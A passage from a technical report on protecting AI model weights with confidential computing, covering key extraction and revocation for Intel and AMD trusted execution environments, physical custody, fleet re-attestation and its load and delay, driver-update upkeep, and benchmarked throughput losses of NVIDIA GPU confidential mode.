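In March 2026, a researcher affiliated with the security company Positive Technologies said he had extracted a key from an Intel platform. Intel (2026) replied that the machines he used lacked current mitigations and recommended settings. Withdrawing trust is easier if a key can be taken only from outdated machines, because Intel can lower their rating and relying parties can refuse them. That remedy fails when the key comes from a machine with the latest firmware.

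The manufacturer could still revoke the individual key, but only if it knows which key the thief copied. The original server keeps running normally, so its owner may notice nothing. A relying party might see the same chip identity in two places at once, which would be strong evidence of a copy. But the thief can take a key from one company's server and use it only with another company, so neither would see both uses. Revoking the keys of every processor of that type would include the stolen one, but it would also cut off all the honest users.

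Recovery can also be unclear to operators. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform* (Elod), a post on Intel's forum, a user asked which steps Intel supports after a key has leaked, whether they require a full recovery cycle and how long they take. An operator needs those answers before an incident. Intel's platforms have a factory reset that creates new keys, but a reset does not by itself make relying parties reject the old key.

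A list of approved machines makes it harder for an attacker to get a usable key. Without one, an attacker can buy a server and extract its key in private. With one, only keys from approved machines are useful, and those machines are presumably in a guarded building, so the attacker has to reach one of them unnoticed. The list does not protect against the staff who maintain those machines.

### What the manufacturers exclude

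AMD responded to the October finding in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), saying it "does not plan to provide mitigations" because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. A month earlier, in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD had given the same answer to a different team whose method needed access to the motherboard.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the October work extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and to Xeon 6, so moving to newer servers offers no protection from it. According to SecurityWeek, Intel also considers attacks that need physical access to be outside its products' threat model. NVIDIA's exclusions for its GPUs, described earlier, include physical attack too.

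In September 2026, a team from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google reported another attack on the memory protection of Intel and AMD servers, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. The attack needs brief physical access, and both companies again placed it outside their threat models.

The exclusion limits what the manufacturers promise, but they sometimes do more. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a flaw that needs physical access and that AMD fixed anyway as an extra layer of defence. The attestation report has a bit showing whether a machine has the fix, so relying parties can require it. That flaw was in firmware, which AMD can update. The researchers who found the September flaw say that no simple software patch would fix it, because the weakness is in the hardware.

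Many customers do not know about these limits. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) criticizes all three manufacturers for not making the exclusion prominent and says that many users make false or misleading claims about the technology. The manufacturers also promote these products for servers in remote places, where physical access is a leading threat. A chip maker can fairly exclude an attack it cannot prevent, but selling the chip for the places where that attack is most likely is harder to defend.

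### Physical custody

An attestation result is therefore only as reliable as the control over physical access to the machine. A company that says its weights are safe on an attested server should also say who has custody of that server. The Ritual employee's essay treats custody as a separate layer of the security claim. The processor provides isolation and measurement, but someone else has to vouch for custody.

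Large cloud providers protect their data centres with guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance. These measures probably stop most outsiders but are less effective against people who are allowed in. For an earlier attack of this kind, SecurityWeek's list of possible attackers includes rogue employees, data-centre technicians, law enforcement and suppliers who could tamper with memory modules before delivery. Access logs and a rule that nobody works on a server alone would make an insider attack harder. A customer can ask for both in a contract and have an auditor check them.

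The customer also needs evidence that its virtual machine is in the provider's data centre. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an attestation report from an ordinary Google Cloud virtual machine with Intel TDX contains no statement from Google that the machine is in one of its data centres. Google publishes the firmware it uses, so someone could run the same firmware elsewhere and get a report that looks the same. Google was reportedly working on a fix, according to the essay.

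Microsoft's Azure provides a signature showing that the machine is running in Azure. But the processor's launch measurement there covers a layer of Microsoft's software, and the customer's own system is measured through that layer. The customer gets better evidence of location but must trust more of Microsoft's code. This is a reasonable trade for a company mainly worried about a forged report from a machine outside Azure.

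A seal on a server's case can show that someone opened it, but only if somebody inspects the seal. There may be no other sign of tampering. KU Leuven (2025) said that maintenance staff, for example, could carry out its researchers' earlier attack "without leaving any trace". A seal also can't show whether someone altered parts before the server arrived.

An enclosure that detects intrusion and erases the keys protects them better because it does not depend on the next inspection. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* reports that AMD has recommended such enclosures to customers with high-risk deployments of some older programmable chips. AMD is also building a protective sensor layer into a new family of adaptive chips, which will not start if someone tampers with the layer. Samples are due in the second half of 2027, and AMD says that tamper-resistant does not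 mean tamper-proof. These chips do not host confidential virtual machines, so AI operators will have to rely on cages, seals and enclosures for some years.

A hardware registry records which organization holds a particular chip. In Intel's published design, Platform Ownership Endorsement, the operator signs an identifier that also appears in the processor's attestation report. A factory reset changes the identifier, so a relying party that requires a current endorsement would reject reports signed with the old key. This would solve much of the problem of recovering from a copied key. But the Ritual employee's essay says that Intel had not yet shipped the tools and that nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD.

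Proof of Cloud, a joint project of several companies, is meant for operators that cannot or will not sign such a statement. People visit the site and confirm that a provider controls a given processor. Checking processors one by one does not scale to a large fleet. According to the essay, the project's public registry could not yet be searched. A visit also shows only where the processor was that day. The project plans continuous monitoring but has not deployed it.

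Either kind of registry would make it much harder to pass off a server in a private lab as one in a cloud data centre, but it would not detect a technician copying a key from a correctly registered machine.

Some blockchain networks let anyone contribute a server and relied on attestation to keep its owner from reading the network's secrets. The October finding undermined this protection because an owner has unlimited physical access to the server. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every network that published a response either already had other controls on who could join or added them afterwards. Secret Network, for example, admits servers hosted on Azure without manual approval but admits others only if they are approved by a vote or are on an approved list.

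These networks gave up some of their openness, which many of them were built to provide. An AI company loses much less, since it usually rents from a few providers and already knows who they are. It should also keep the number of providers small, because each additional operator that holds the weights is another place they can leak from.

Meta said that its WhatsApp service has protections that would stop an attacker with a copied key from impersonating its servers, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. But someone with access to a genuine server might still be able to read its memory, and only controlling physical access to the building addresses that risk.

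All four measures are weakest when a developer ships its model to a customer's own site, where the customer employs the technicians. The developer can ask for a sealed enclosure and unannounced inspections, but it would still rely mainly on the contract and the customer's reputation. If theft of the model would do serious damage, the developer would do better to put the server in a data centre run by an independent third party.

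## Repeating the check across a fleet

A revoked certificate or a stricter firmware rule has no effect on a running server until it is checked again. Attestation typically happens only at start-up, so a company that wants to act on such changes before the next restart has to repeat it, which is called re-attestation. This takes little computing time, but the reference values it relies on need regular upkeep.

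### What a second check can detect

A later check repeats the start-up procedure with a new nonce, and the relying party applies its current policy to the result. A valid signature shows that the chip is still running and can still sign.

Most of the report will match the one from start-up, because the hashes describe what the machine loaded then. If an attacker later took control of an approved program through a flaw in it, the start-up hash would still match.

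Hardware changes often trigger a new start-up check anyway, so the main new information in a repeated check comes from outside the machine. NVIDIA may have revoked a certificate, Intel may have lowered a rating, or the company may have raised its minimum firmware version. A missing reply is also worth investigating, though the company can't tell remotely whether the cause is a loose cable or a stolen server.

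### Runtime registers and file logs

To find out what has happened since start-up, the relying party needs measurements that the machine adds while it runs. Ordinary servers keep these in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip with registers that software can add to but not overwrite. Keylime's *Attestation Security*, the documentation of an open-source attestation project, explains how a register changes with each new log entry:

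new register value = H(old register value, log entry)

where H is a hash function. The machine sends the verifier its log and a signed copy of the register. The verifier recalculates the hashes in order and compares the result with the signed value. If someone has deleted or changed an earlier entry, the two differ. Only a reboot clears the register. The four extra registers in an Intel TDX report work in much the same way.

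Linux can fill such a log through its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which hashes files as the system opens or runs them. Keylime collects the log at regular intervals and compares it with a list of approved files. According to Keylime's *Run-time Integrity Monitoring*, the machine enters a failed state if a file covered by the policy is missing from the list.

In *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019), researchers ran an unlisted script on a server as a test. Keylime can detect such a violation in under a second, then revoke the server's network and disk encryption keys to isolate it. The researchers also compiled the Linux kernel while IMA measured every program that ran and every file the administrator account read. They saw no noticeable slowdown, but they did not test an AI workload.

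A file log records a file's hash when the system accesses the file, and Keylime warns that this does not guarantee the file's current state. The TPM also does not check who is adding an entry. The kernel keeps the log, so a compromised kernel can keep a false one. *PDRIMA* (2025) notes that many projects have extended IMA without removing this dependence. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) measures an application each time it calls protected code, but it also assumes that nobody can modify the kernel after boot.

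The logs also produce false alarms and can miss changes. Sasaki and colleagues summarize experiments by Ruffin and others on Keylime and IMA, in which unexpected operating-system updates made healthy machines fail the check. The experiments also found five weaknesses that could let a change go undetected.

| Event after start-up | Repeated start-up measurements | File log |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA revokes a certificate | Detected through the status query | Not covered |
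| The company raises its minimum firmware version | Detected | Not covered |
| Someone runs an unapproved program | Not detected | Detected if the logging policy covers it |
| An attacker alters an approved program in memory | Not detected | Not detected |
| An approved program records users' prompts | Not detected | Not detected |

In a confidential virtual machine, the TPM is often emulated in software. Keylime points out that no certification programme exists for these virtual TPMs, so the processor's report should cover the software that provides one. The verifier also has to link each signed register to one virtual machine, because a hostile host could make copies. At the time of writing, Keylime's documentation said the project had no specific support for trusted execution environments, so operators would have to build this link themselves.

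Blocking an unapproved program before it runs is safer than discovering it later in a log. *PS-UIE* (2026) proposes a monitor for confidential virtual machines that checks each program when it is about to run. Each rule combines an event, a role, a file hash and a decision to allow or deny. The monitor accepts only signed sets of rules, and a version counter prevents anyone from reinstalling an old set. Because every program is checked before it runs, an attacker has no interval between checks to exploit, but a mistake in the rules could stop the model server immediately.

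A model server should be easier to monitor this way than an office computer, because it runs the same few programs for weeks. A short list of approved files is practical if the company builds the whole virtual machine itself and blocks automatic updates.

There is no agreed standard for repeating attestation across a fleet. Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues argue in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* (2026) that attestation usually covers only a few components and needs several layers of evidence to be reliable. MITRE's draft *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, open for comment until 31 August 2026, comes from a working group convened because the industry had no standard approach. Invary's *Continuous Remote Attestation for the AI Era* describes the draft's three layers as the platform, the software image and the running system. Invary helped write the draft and sells products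 for the third layer, so its view that runtime checks are becoming "foundational" is not neutral, but it is probably right that the industry has the least structure for the running system.

### How long trust can outlast a compromise

Suppose somebody discovers that a certificate is no longer safe. The longest time before relying parties stop trusting it is

delay = publication delay + lifetime of cached status answers + re-attestation interval + lifetime of tokens already issued

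The publication delay runs from the discovery until the manufacturer revokes the certificate. A verifier that saved a "good" answer just before the revocation may keep using it until it expires. A server that passes a check just before that expiry remains trusted until its next check. If the relying party can issue tokens between checks based on the last result, a token issued just before the next check extends that trust by the token's lifetime.

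Here is an example that uses documented values for two of the four terms.

| Term | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Publication delay | 48 hours | Illustrative |
| Cached status answer | 24 hours | NVIDIA's sample status response |
| Re-attestation interval | 10 minutes | Illustrative |
| Token lifetime | 5 minutes | Intel's sample token |
| Longest delay | 72 hours 15 minutes | Sum |

The ten-minute interval accounts for less than 1% of the total. Checking every minute would save only nine minutes.

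An operator can shorten the cache term. According to NVIDIA's *OCSP Client*, the company's toolkit keeps a status answer until the operator's time limit or the response's next-update time, whichever comes first. A one-hour limit would reduce the total to 49 hours 15 minutes. NVIDIA's answers are valid for one day, which is fairly short by web standards. The rules for public website certificates, as quoted in a Red Hat bug report, allow between 8 hours and 10 days.

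Operators cannot control the publication delay, which can last months, as it did with the AMD flaw described earlier. If the manufacturer raises a minimum version instead of revoking a certificate, the time the company takes to change its policy replaces the cache term.

The interval between checks matters much more for runtime logs. A company that finds an unapproved program in a file log does not have to wait for a manufacturer to publish anything, so the delay is only the interval plus the token's lifetime. With five-minute tokens, the delay is 15 minutes for a check every ten minutes and 65 minutes for an hourly one.

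The formula also assumes that the relying party acts on a failed check, which by itself does not remove weights already in memory.

### The load on the status service

The number of status queries depends on the size of the fleet:

queries per second = devices × queries per check ÷ interval in seconds

With 10,000 GPUs, ten queries per check and a check every ten minutes, the load is 10,000 × 10 ÷ 600, or about 167 queries a second. These inputs are illustrative, but ten queries per check is plausible because Intel's sample result covers three certificate chains for each GPU, and a chain usually contains several certificates.

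Most of those certificates are the same for every GPU of a given model and software version, so the verifier can save their status and reuse it. Only the device identity certificate is unique to each chip, so each check needs one query, or about 17 a second.

The table below combines the two formulas. It keeps the 48-hour publication delay and the five-minute token, and assumes the verifier caches the status of shared certificates for 24 hours.

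| Interval | Queries per second without caching | Longest delay without caching | Queries per second with caching | Longest delay for a shared certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up only, with a restart every 30 days | 0.04 | 32 days | 0.004 | 33 days |
| 12 hours | 2.3 | 60 hours | 0.23 | 84 hours |
| 1 hour | 28 | 49 hours | 2.8 | 73 hours |
| 10 minutes | 167 | 48 hours | 17 | 72 hours |

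Most of the benefit comes from repeating the check at all. Checking every 12 hours instead of only at start-up shortens the delay by about a month, while moving from hourly checks to one every ten minutes shortens it by 50 minutes and multiplies the load by six. An hourly check seems enough for most fleets that rely on start-up measurements. A company that also collects file logs has more reason to check every few minutes.

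Caching does not lengthen the delay for a single revoked GPU as long as the verifier still requests a fresh answer for that GPU's own certificate. If the verifier caches that answer for a day too, the average load falls to about one query every nine seconds, but checks made during that day cannot detect a new revocation.

In *Enclave key generation + OIDC discovery for NRAS*, a user asked NVIDIA for guidance on this trade-off and complained that NVIDIA had documented no caching strategy or recommended refresh interval. The toolkit lets operators set a time limit, so in practice each company has to choose its own.

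Intel's published limit for its combined service, Intel Trust Authority, is 1,000 requests every five minutes, and the service may reject any beyond that. One request can cover up to eight GPUs, so checking 10,000 GPUs in 1,250 full servers every ten minutes would take 625 requests per five minutes. If each check also needed a separate request for its nonce, the total would be 1,250, and the operator would have to lengthen the interval to at least 12.5 minutes. Sending one request per GPU every ten minutes would take 5,000 requests per five minutes, even without the nonce requests.

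These are averages, and real check-ins are less evenly spaced. If all 1,250 servers check in on the hour, or start together after a power failure, some will exceed the limit and have to try again. The operator can spread out the hourly checks by giving each server a random offset, and should decide in advance which servers start first after a power failure.

### How long one check takes

Reliable timings are scarce. Schambach and colleagues ran 100 attestations of an Intel confidential virtual machine with one H200 and measured an average of 1.16 seconds from request to result. Conditions were favourable because the verifier ran on the same host, which removed network delay, and Intel's certificates were already cached. The team also had to skip any GPU measurements the verifier did not recognize and, because the processor was a pre-production model, Intel's signature-checking function. A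 full check over the internet would probably take longer.

The same team's check of the AI application took another 0.015 seconds on average. The standard deviation was 0.15 seconds, ten times the average, so the timing evidently varied a lot between runs.

Bodea and colleagues measured much longer times in their system for AI agents. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds, each averaged over 100 runs. The model probably takes longest because its files are large. Attesting a user's input and the agent's output added about 0.2 seconds. Caching attestation reports can reduce many of these times, but reusing a cached report doesn't check the system again.

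*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) did not measure attestation latency or start-up time, and NVIDIA's own B300 tests cover only performance while a model is serving requests. There seems to be no reliable published figure for an eight-GPU server, or for a check that goes through NVIDIA's remote service. An operator needs to measure both on its own machines, preferably also during a mass restart.

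The time a check takes is unlikely to matter much for a server that runs for weeks. Even a ten-second check every hour would take up only 0.3% of the time, and the model should be able to keep serving requests while a separate program collects the evidence.

### One driver update

The larger cost is the work of keeping reference values current. An example is the GPU driver 595.71.05, which NVIDIA released on 28 April 2026 according to *Version 595.71.05(Linux)/596.36(Windows)* (2026). To move a fleet to it, an operator might do the following:

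1. Check NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* for the exact combination of GPU, VBIOS, driver and confidential mode. The matrix also gives the status of the reference file, which may be on hold.
2. Fetch the driver's reference file, check its signature and keep a copy.
3. Build a new virtual machine image containing the driver and record its measurement. If the company uses file logs, add the hash of every changed file to the approved list.
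4. Start a few test servers, attest them and run the model.
5. Add the new driver version and the new image's measurement to the key-release policy, next to the old ones.
6. Update the fleet in batches.
7. Remove the old values from the policy.

The order matters. If the operator updates servers before step 5, they restart and cannot get their keys.

A driver update sometimes also requires new VBIOS firmware, which adds a second reference file and may be hard to undo. For example, NVIDIA does not support downgrading its firmware for eight-GPU Hopper servers from version 1.8.0 or later to version 1.7.1 or earlier. The requirements can also change soon after publication. NVIDIA (2025) first issued its release notes for confidential mode in August 2025 and revised them that same month to update the VBIOS version for Blackwell GPUs. Anyone who had copied the original version number into a policy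 had to correct it.

Driver updates arrive irregularly. NVIDIA released driver 595.58.03 on 24 March 2026, 35 days before the driver in the example, and 595.91.07 on 3 August, 97 days after it. The verifier's software also changes. NVIDIA's attestation toolkit went from version 1.0.0 in January 2026 to 1.2.0 in March, with two releases in between. Intel is retiring its request format for single GPUs, and the replacement puts the results in a different part of the token, so operators have to rewrite policies that read them.

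For illustration, suppose a company approves 20 changes a year across its drivers, firmware, operating system and verifier, and spends three working days on each. That is 60 days, or more than a quarter of one engineer's working year. The amount of work depends mainly on how many different configurations the company runs, which is a good reason to keep a fleet uniform. Ten thousand identical servers need little more work than a hundred, while a fleet with three server models and two generations of GPU could need several times as much.

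### When the lookup fails

A server can fail a repeated check for reasons that have nothing to do with an attack. NVIDIA's troubleshooting guide covers the common ones.

| Failure | Possible cause | What NVIDIA advises |
|---|---|---|
| No reference file for the driver or VBIOS version | Confidential computing may not support that version | Check the supported versions; if the problem continues, stop using the version and report it |
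| Expired certificate on a reference file | The release is old | Update to a newer version |
| Measurements do not match | Wrong settings, or an altered device or software | Reset the GPU, reload the driver and attest again; stop using it if the failure continues |
| The software cannot read the GPU's report | A software fault or interruption | Restart the virtual machine |
| Network error | An unreliable connection | Make the connection reliable; the tool retries before it gives up |

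An operator cannot keep a stable driver indefinitely, because the certificate behind the driver's reference file expires. After that, a server could fail attestation even though nobody has changed anything.

Intel's client software for C returns an error if any GPU in the server has an unsupported architecture, so one such GPU in an eight-GPU server leaves the other seven without a result.

Repairs can cause a mismatch too. On some Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA's diagnostics permanently disable a faulty memory channel so the customer does not have to return the chip. The repair changes the measurements, and NVIDIA warns in an advisory that attestation can then fail with drivers from r550.0 to r550.90.12. NVIDIA says such failures are not a security vulnerability, but an operator that did not know about the advisory might reasonably suspect tampering.

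Even rare errors occur often when a large fleet is checked frequently. Ten thousand GPUs checked every ten minutes produce 1.44 million results a day. If one in 100,000 failed for a harmless reason, the operator would get about 14 false alarms daily. Automatically shutting down a server after one failure would cause needless outages. It is usually better to repeat the check once and, if it fails again, withhold new keys and ask an engineer to investigate. A revoked certificate is an exception because a retry will not fix it.

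### Network cards and switches

Devices other than GPUs also have certificates and measured firmware. The reference-file service also lists firmware for switches and network cards, according to a wiki page at the IETF. NVIDIA's status service has covered NVSwitch certificates since August 2024, about a year after it began covering those of the H100.

BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors, has a chain of six certificates. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains that the first three come with the card's software image and that NVIDIA installs the fourth during production. The card generates the last two each time it starts. One contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the earliest firmware that can change, and the other contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards. The card signs its measurements with the key for the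 sixth certificate.

The card can also store certificate chains supplied by the customer, which would suit an owner that wants to issue its own device certificates. But NVIDIA's reference files for BlueField-3 leave out some of the card's measurements, so a verifier has to ignore those or get reference values for them some other way.

The file formats differ as well. In April 2025, the ConnectX-7 network card was the only product on the service whose reference files used a newer format, CoRIM. According to the wiki page, the ConnectX-7 file does not label its reference values with the product they belong to, and one of its five measurements has no public explanation for that card. Software that reads GPU reference files therefore needs extra work before it can check a network card.

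Suppose each of the 1,250 servers has four switches and eight network cards in addition to its eight GPUs. The fleet then has 25,000 devices to check instead of 10,000. At one status query per device every ten minutes, the load rises from 17 to about 42 queries a second, which is still modest. The operator also has to follow at least four firmware versions, up from two for the GPU alone. Intel's combined request covers only GPUs, so everything else needs a separate process.

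Not every device needs to be on the list. In Protected PCIe mode, the relying party has to trust the switches because they carry unencrypted data. A network card that only carries traffic already encrypted inside the virtual machine can delay or drop that traffic but cannot read it, so the company can leave the card out unless it later uses the card to encrypt the traffic.

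## What confidential mode costs in speed, memory and visibility

Repeated attestation takes up very little of a server's time. Confidential mode itself slows the server more because traffic to and from the GPU stays encrypted for as long as the model runs, and attesting less often would not reduce that slowdown.

Published figures for how much of its output a server loses in confidential mode range from about 1% to more than 60%. Much of that variation comes from differences in the software that serves the model and the kind of requests it gets. Output is usually measured in tokens per second. Tokens here are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, not the signed attestation results that are also called tokens.

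### Paired runs on eight B200s

The most detailed Blackwell results come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by Amean Asad and Ansgar Grunseid of Confidential.ai. Their company works in confidential computing, so it benefits if customers think the performance loss is small, but their method is good. They ran each test twice on one server with eight B200 GPUs, using the same disks and GPUs, and changed only the GPU's confidential mode and the virtual machine's Intel TDX protection. They also rebooted before each measurement, because an early test without a reboot showed a 16% loss on a workload that really loses 2%.

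| Workload | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Serving on four GPUs | 1.5% less throughput |
| Serving on eight GPUs | About 3% less throughput |
| Serving on one GPU with unpatched software | 34–39% less throughput |
| Serving on one GPU with patched software | Under 1% less throughput |
| Training on eight GPUs | Steps 10–13% longer |
| GPU memory | 700 MB, whatever the workload |

The first two rows are for MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters that uses about 6 billion of them for each token. The server handled 32 requests at a time, each with a 1,024-token prompt and a 2,048-token answer. The pair repeated these runs five times in each mode. Two sessions on eight GPUs gave losses of 2.8% and 3.6%.

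Most of the paper's other serving figures are less precise because they come from single runs. Two single runs at this setting gave losses of 1.1% and 4.8%, so a difference of a point or two between rows could be run-to-run variation.

Long answers also make the measured loss smaller. Shortening the answers to 256 tokens raised the loss on eight GPUs to 14.4%. A service that answers in a paragraph should therefore expect a much larger loss than the 3% that might apply to one that writes essays.

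Four GPUs delivered 94% of the throughput of eight, so an operator with eight GPUs could serve nearly twice as many users by running two copies of the model on four GPUs each. This would save more than eliminating the encryption overhead. Spreading a model over more GPUs than it needs wastes money whether or not confidential mode is on.

### Other measurements

NVIDIA's tests on B300 GPUs agree fairly well with these figures. With a 397-billion-parameter model, throughput fell by 1.0–7.5%, depending on the load and the length of the prompts. NVIDIA used patched serving software and ran the comparison without an option meant to speed up exchanges between GPUs. If that option would have made ordinary mode faster, the real gap is wider. NVIDIA says it also measured the delay before the first token, but its results table omits it.

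The measurement with the least commercial interest behind it is from Mozilla. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested one H100 rented from Google Cloud. They report throughput gaps of 17.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 21.1% for a 30-billion-parameter one, as percentages of throughput in confidential mode. As percentages of throughput in ordinary mode, which Asad and Grunseid use, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%.

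Wang and colleagues sent the smaller model ten requests a second, although another of their tests suggests the server could finish only about 1.5. The throughput figures are therefore a fair measure of capacity, but the delays before the first token, which they label as 280 seconds in ordinary mode and 341 in confidential mode, mostly measure how long requests waited in the queue.

Academic measurements of the performance loss differ widely. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), who work at ETH Zurich and had some support from Intel, measured losses of 4–8% on an H100. They compared two types of machine rented from Azure, so differences between the servers may have affected the result. Schambach and colleagues measured losses of 35.0–62.8% on an H200 with a model of similar size. Both teams found that the loss shrinks as the server handles more requests together,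 but nobody seems to have explained why Schambach's losses are so much larger.

Two more companies have reported large performance losses from confidential computing, and their figures are more believable because they sell it. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested B300s for Phala. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, tested B300s and H200s for Tinfoil.

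| Measured by | Their interest | GPU | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Confidential-computing company | 8 B200s, patched software | About 3% |
| NVIDIA | Manufacturer | B300, patched software | 1.0–7.5% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | University, with Intel support | H100 | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Mozilla | H100 | 15.0% and 17.5% |
| Yin and Wang | Confidential-computing company | B300, default software | 13–28% |
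| Verma and Drean | Confidential-computing company | 8 B300s, default software | 30–48% |
| Schambach and colleagues | University and a software vendor | H200 | 35.0–62.8% |

The low figures for Blackwell all depend on patched software. An operator who installs a standard serving program and turns on confidential mode should expect figures nearer the middle of the table. Wang and colleagues suggest initially reserving 15–25% extra capacity, then testing with real requests, which seems sensible for a single H100.

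The slowdown from confidential mode can go unnoticed while a server has spare capacity. When Yin and Wang limited a server to about 1.2 requests a second, confidential mode reduced its throughput by only 1.1%. The operator notices the slowdown when the server is full, which may happen sooner than expected. In the Mozilla tests, the 30-billion-parameter model stopped gaining throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode and about 40 in ordinary mode.

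### A fixed cost for each command

The GPU's calculations run at nearly full speed in confidential mode. Yin and Wang timed large matrix multiplications on a B300 at 99.8% of the ordinary rate. The slowdown comes from moving commands and data in and out of the GPU.

To produce each token, the processor sends the GPU a long series of commands, each to run a calculation or copy a result. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds for one command in ordinary mode and 15.7 in confidential mode, where the command travels through an encrypted channel. Confidential mode adds about 12 microseconds to each command, regardless of how much work the command starts.

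Their worked example is a 9-billion-parameter model on one B200, handling eight requests at a time with the open-source serving program vLLM. In each step the GPU produces one token for every request, which takes about 185 commands:

185 commands × 12 microseconds = 2.22 milliseconds

In confidential mode the step grew from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds, an increase of 2.28 milliseconds, or 51%. The commands account for nearly all of the increase. Throughput fell by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens a second. Both figures describe the same slowdown, so a buyer comparing two benchmarks needs to know whether each one reports step time or throughput.

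The formula is less accurate on the paper's own artificial test. That test sends 181 commands per step, which at 12 microseconds each should add about 2.2 milliseconds, but the step took 3.7 milliseconds longer. The paper describes 12 microseconds as a minimum and reports about 31 microseconds per command when eight GPUs shared one confidential machine.

Yin and Wang explain vLLM's slowdown differently, attributing 1.54 seconds of a 1.56-second slowdown to 1,138 small memory operations that had become 44 times slower. In both explanations the slowdown occurs at the connection between processor and GPU, but an operator has to know which applies, because reducing the number of commands does not fix slow copies.

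The fixed overhead matters less with larger batches of requests, because the GPU spends longer calculating each step while the number of commands stays about the same. Asad and Grunseid expect the 51% increase in their example to shrink towards 15% at the batch sizes used in production.

The processor can also record a series of commands once and replay it with a single command, a feature NVIDIA calls CUDA graphs. In the artificial test, recording the whole step cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%. Real serving programs usually record the step in pieces, which is why vLLM still sent about 185 commands.

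### The copy that makes the GPU wait

The 34–39% loss on one GPU has a related cause. After each step, the serving program copies the new tokens back from the GPU. In ordinary mode, it prepares the next step while the copy is under way. In confidential mode, the GPU cannot write directly into the virtual machine's private memory, so the encrypted data passes through a shared buffer. The copy request does not return until the data has arrived, so the program cannot prepare the next step during the copy, and the GPU sits idle.

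Asad and Grunseid saw this with an 8-billion-parameter model and SGLang, another open-source serving program. With 64 requests at a time, the GPU was busy 57% of the time, down from 74%, and throughput dropped by 39%.

A patch gives the copy to a separate worker so the main program can continue. The paper reports a loss of under 1% after patching, but for a 72-billion-parameter model, which would probably have lost less than a small model even without the patch. For the small model, the paper reports that the patch cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, close to the 5.48 milliseconds in ordinary mode. The patch therefore seems to fix most of the problem for small models too.

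When Yin and Wang wrote their paper, the main serving programs did not yet include this change as standard. In the meantime, an operator using vLLM has the simpler option of turning off overlapped scheduling with one setting, which recovered 57% of the lost throughput in Yin and Wang's test. Overlapped scheduling saves about 3 milliseconds per step in ordinary mode but adds about 4 milliseconds in confidential mode.

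Other ways of speeding up a server can also be less effective in confidential mode. In speculative decoding, the server guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them together, which requires extra exchanges between the processor and the GPU. Verma and Drean found that turning it on raised the overhead on one Blackwell GPU from 21–26% to about 70%. An operator should therefore retest each such feature in confidential mode.

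People chatting with a model may not notice the slowdown, because 8.28 milliseconds per token is far below the 200 milliseconds per word that Chrapek and colleagues take as a normal reading speed. The slowdown matters more when a program waits for a long answer. At the unpatched speeds that Asad and Grunseid measured, 10,000 tokens take 83 seconds instead of 55.

### Traffic between GPUs

When a model is spread over several GPUs, they exchange partial results for every token. Blackwell encrypts the links between them, and Asad and Grunseid measured 11–18% less bandwidth for direct transfers. They report a 10% loss for operations in which all the GPUs combine their results, but their measurements show a drop from 185 to 156 GB/s, which is about 16%.

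This overhead grows with the amount of data, so larger batches do not make it proportionally smaller, as they do with the overhead of commands. It is highest while the GPUs process the prompt, because they then exchange results for many tokens at once. Longer answers reduce the average overhead because the GPUs process the prompt only once and then exchange much less data for each new token.

Confidential mode slows communication between GPUs even when their links are not encrypted. Verma and Drean found that it added 10–15 microseconds to each small exchange between B300s, whose links are encrypted, and 9–13 microseconds between H200s, whose links are not. They attribute the delay that encryption doesn't explain to work in NVIDIA's closed firmware, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

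In confidential mode, Blackwell GPUs also can't use the switch chips to add up their results. The switches are outside the trusted boundary and receive only encrypted data, so the GPUs have to do the additions themselves, which is more secure but slower.

Operators can reduce the traffic by changing how they divide the model. With tensor parallelism, the GPUs share the work inside each layer and must repeatedly combine their results. Asad and Grunseid measured a 14.5% loss with 32,000-token prompts for a model divided partly this way. A different model, whose attention layers they did not split, lost only 1.9% at the same prompt length. The comparison is imperfect because the models differ, but the trend within each supports the explanation. As prompts grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, the loss rose in the first model and fell in the second.

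Confidential mode is a bigger problem for a model spread over several servers, because it does not support GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory directly. The data has to pass through the CPU at both ends instead. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 GB/s for confidential H100 servers, compared with 40 GB/s for ordinary ones.

### Training

Training requires a lot of traffic between GPUs. When Asad and Grunseid trained a 41-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, confidential mode increased the time per step from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds, or 13%. The increase was 11% for a second model of about the same size, which uses only part of its weights for each token.

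Their headline range of 10–13% leaves out a third result. When they trained the first model with 8-bit numbers, which normally saves memory and calculation, the step took 24% longer. They recommend 16-bit numbers for confidential training.

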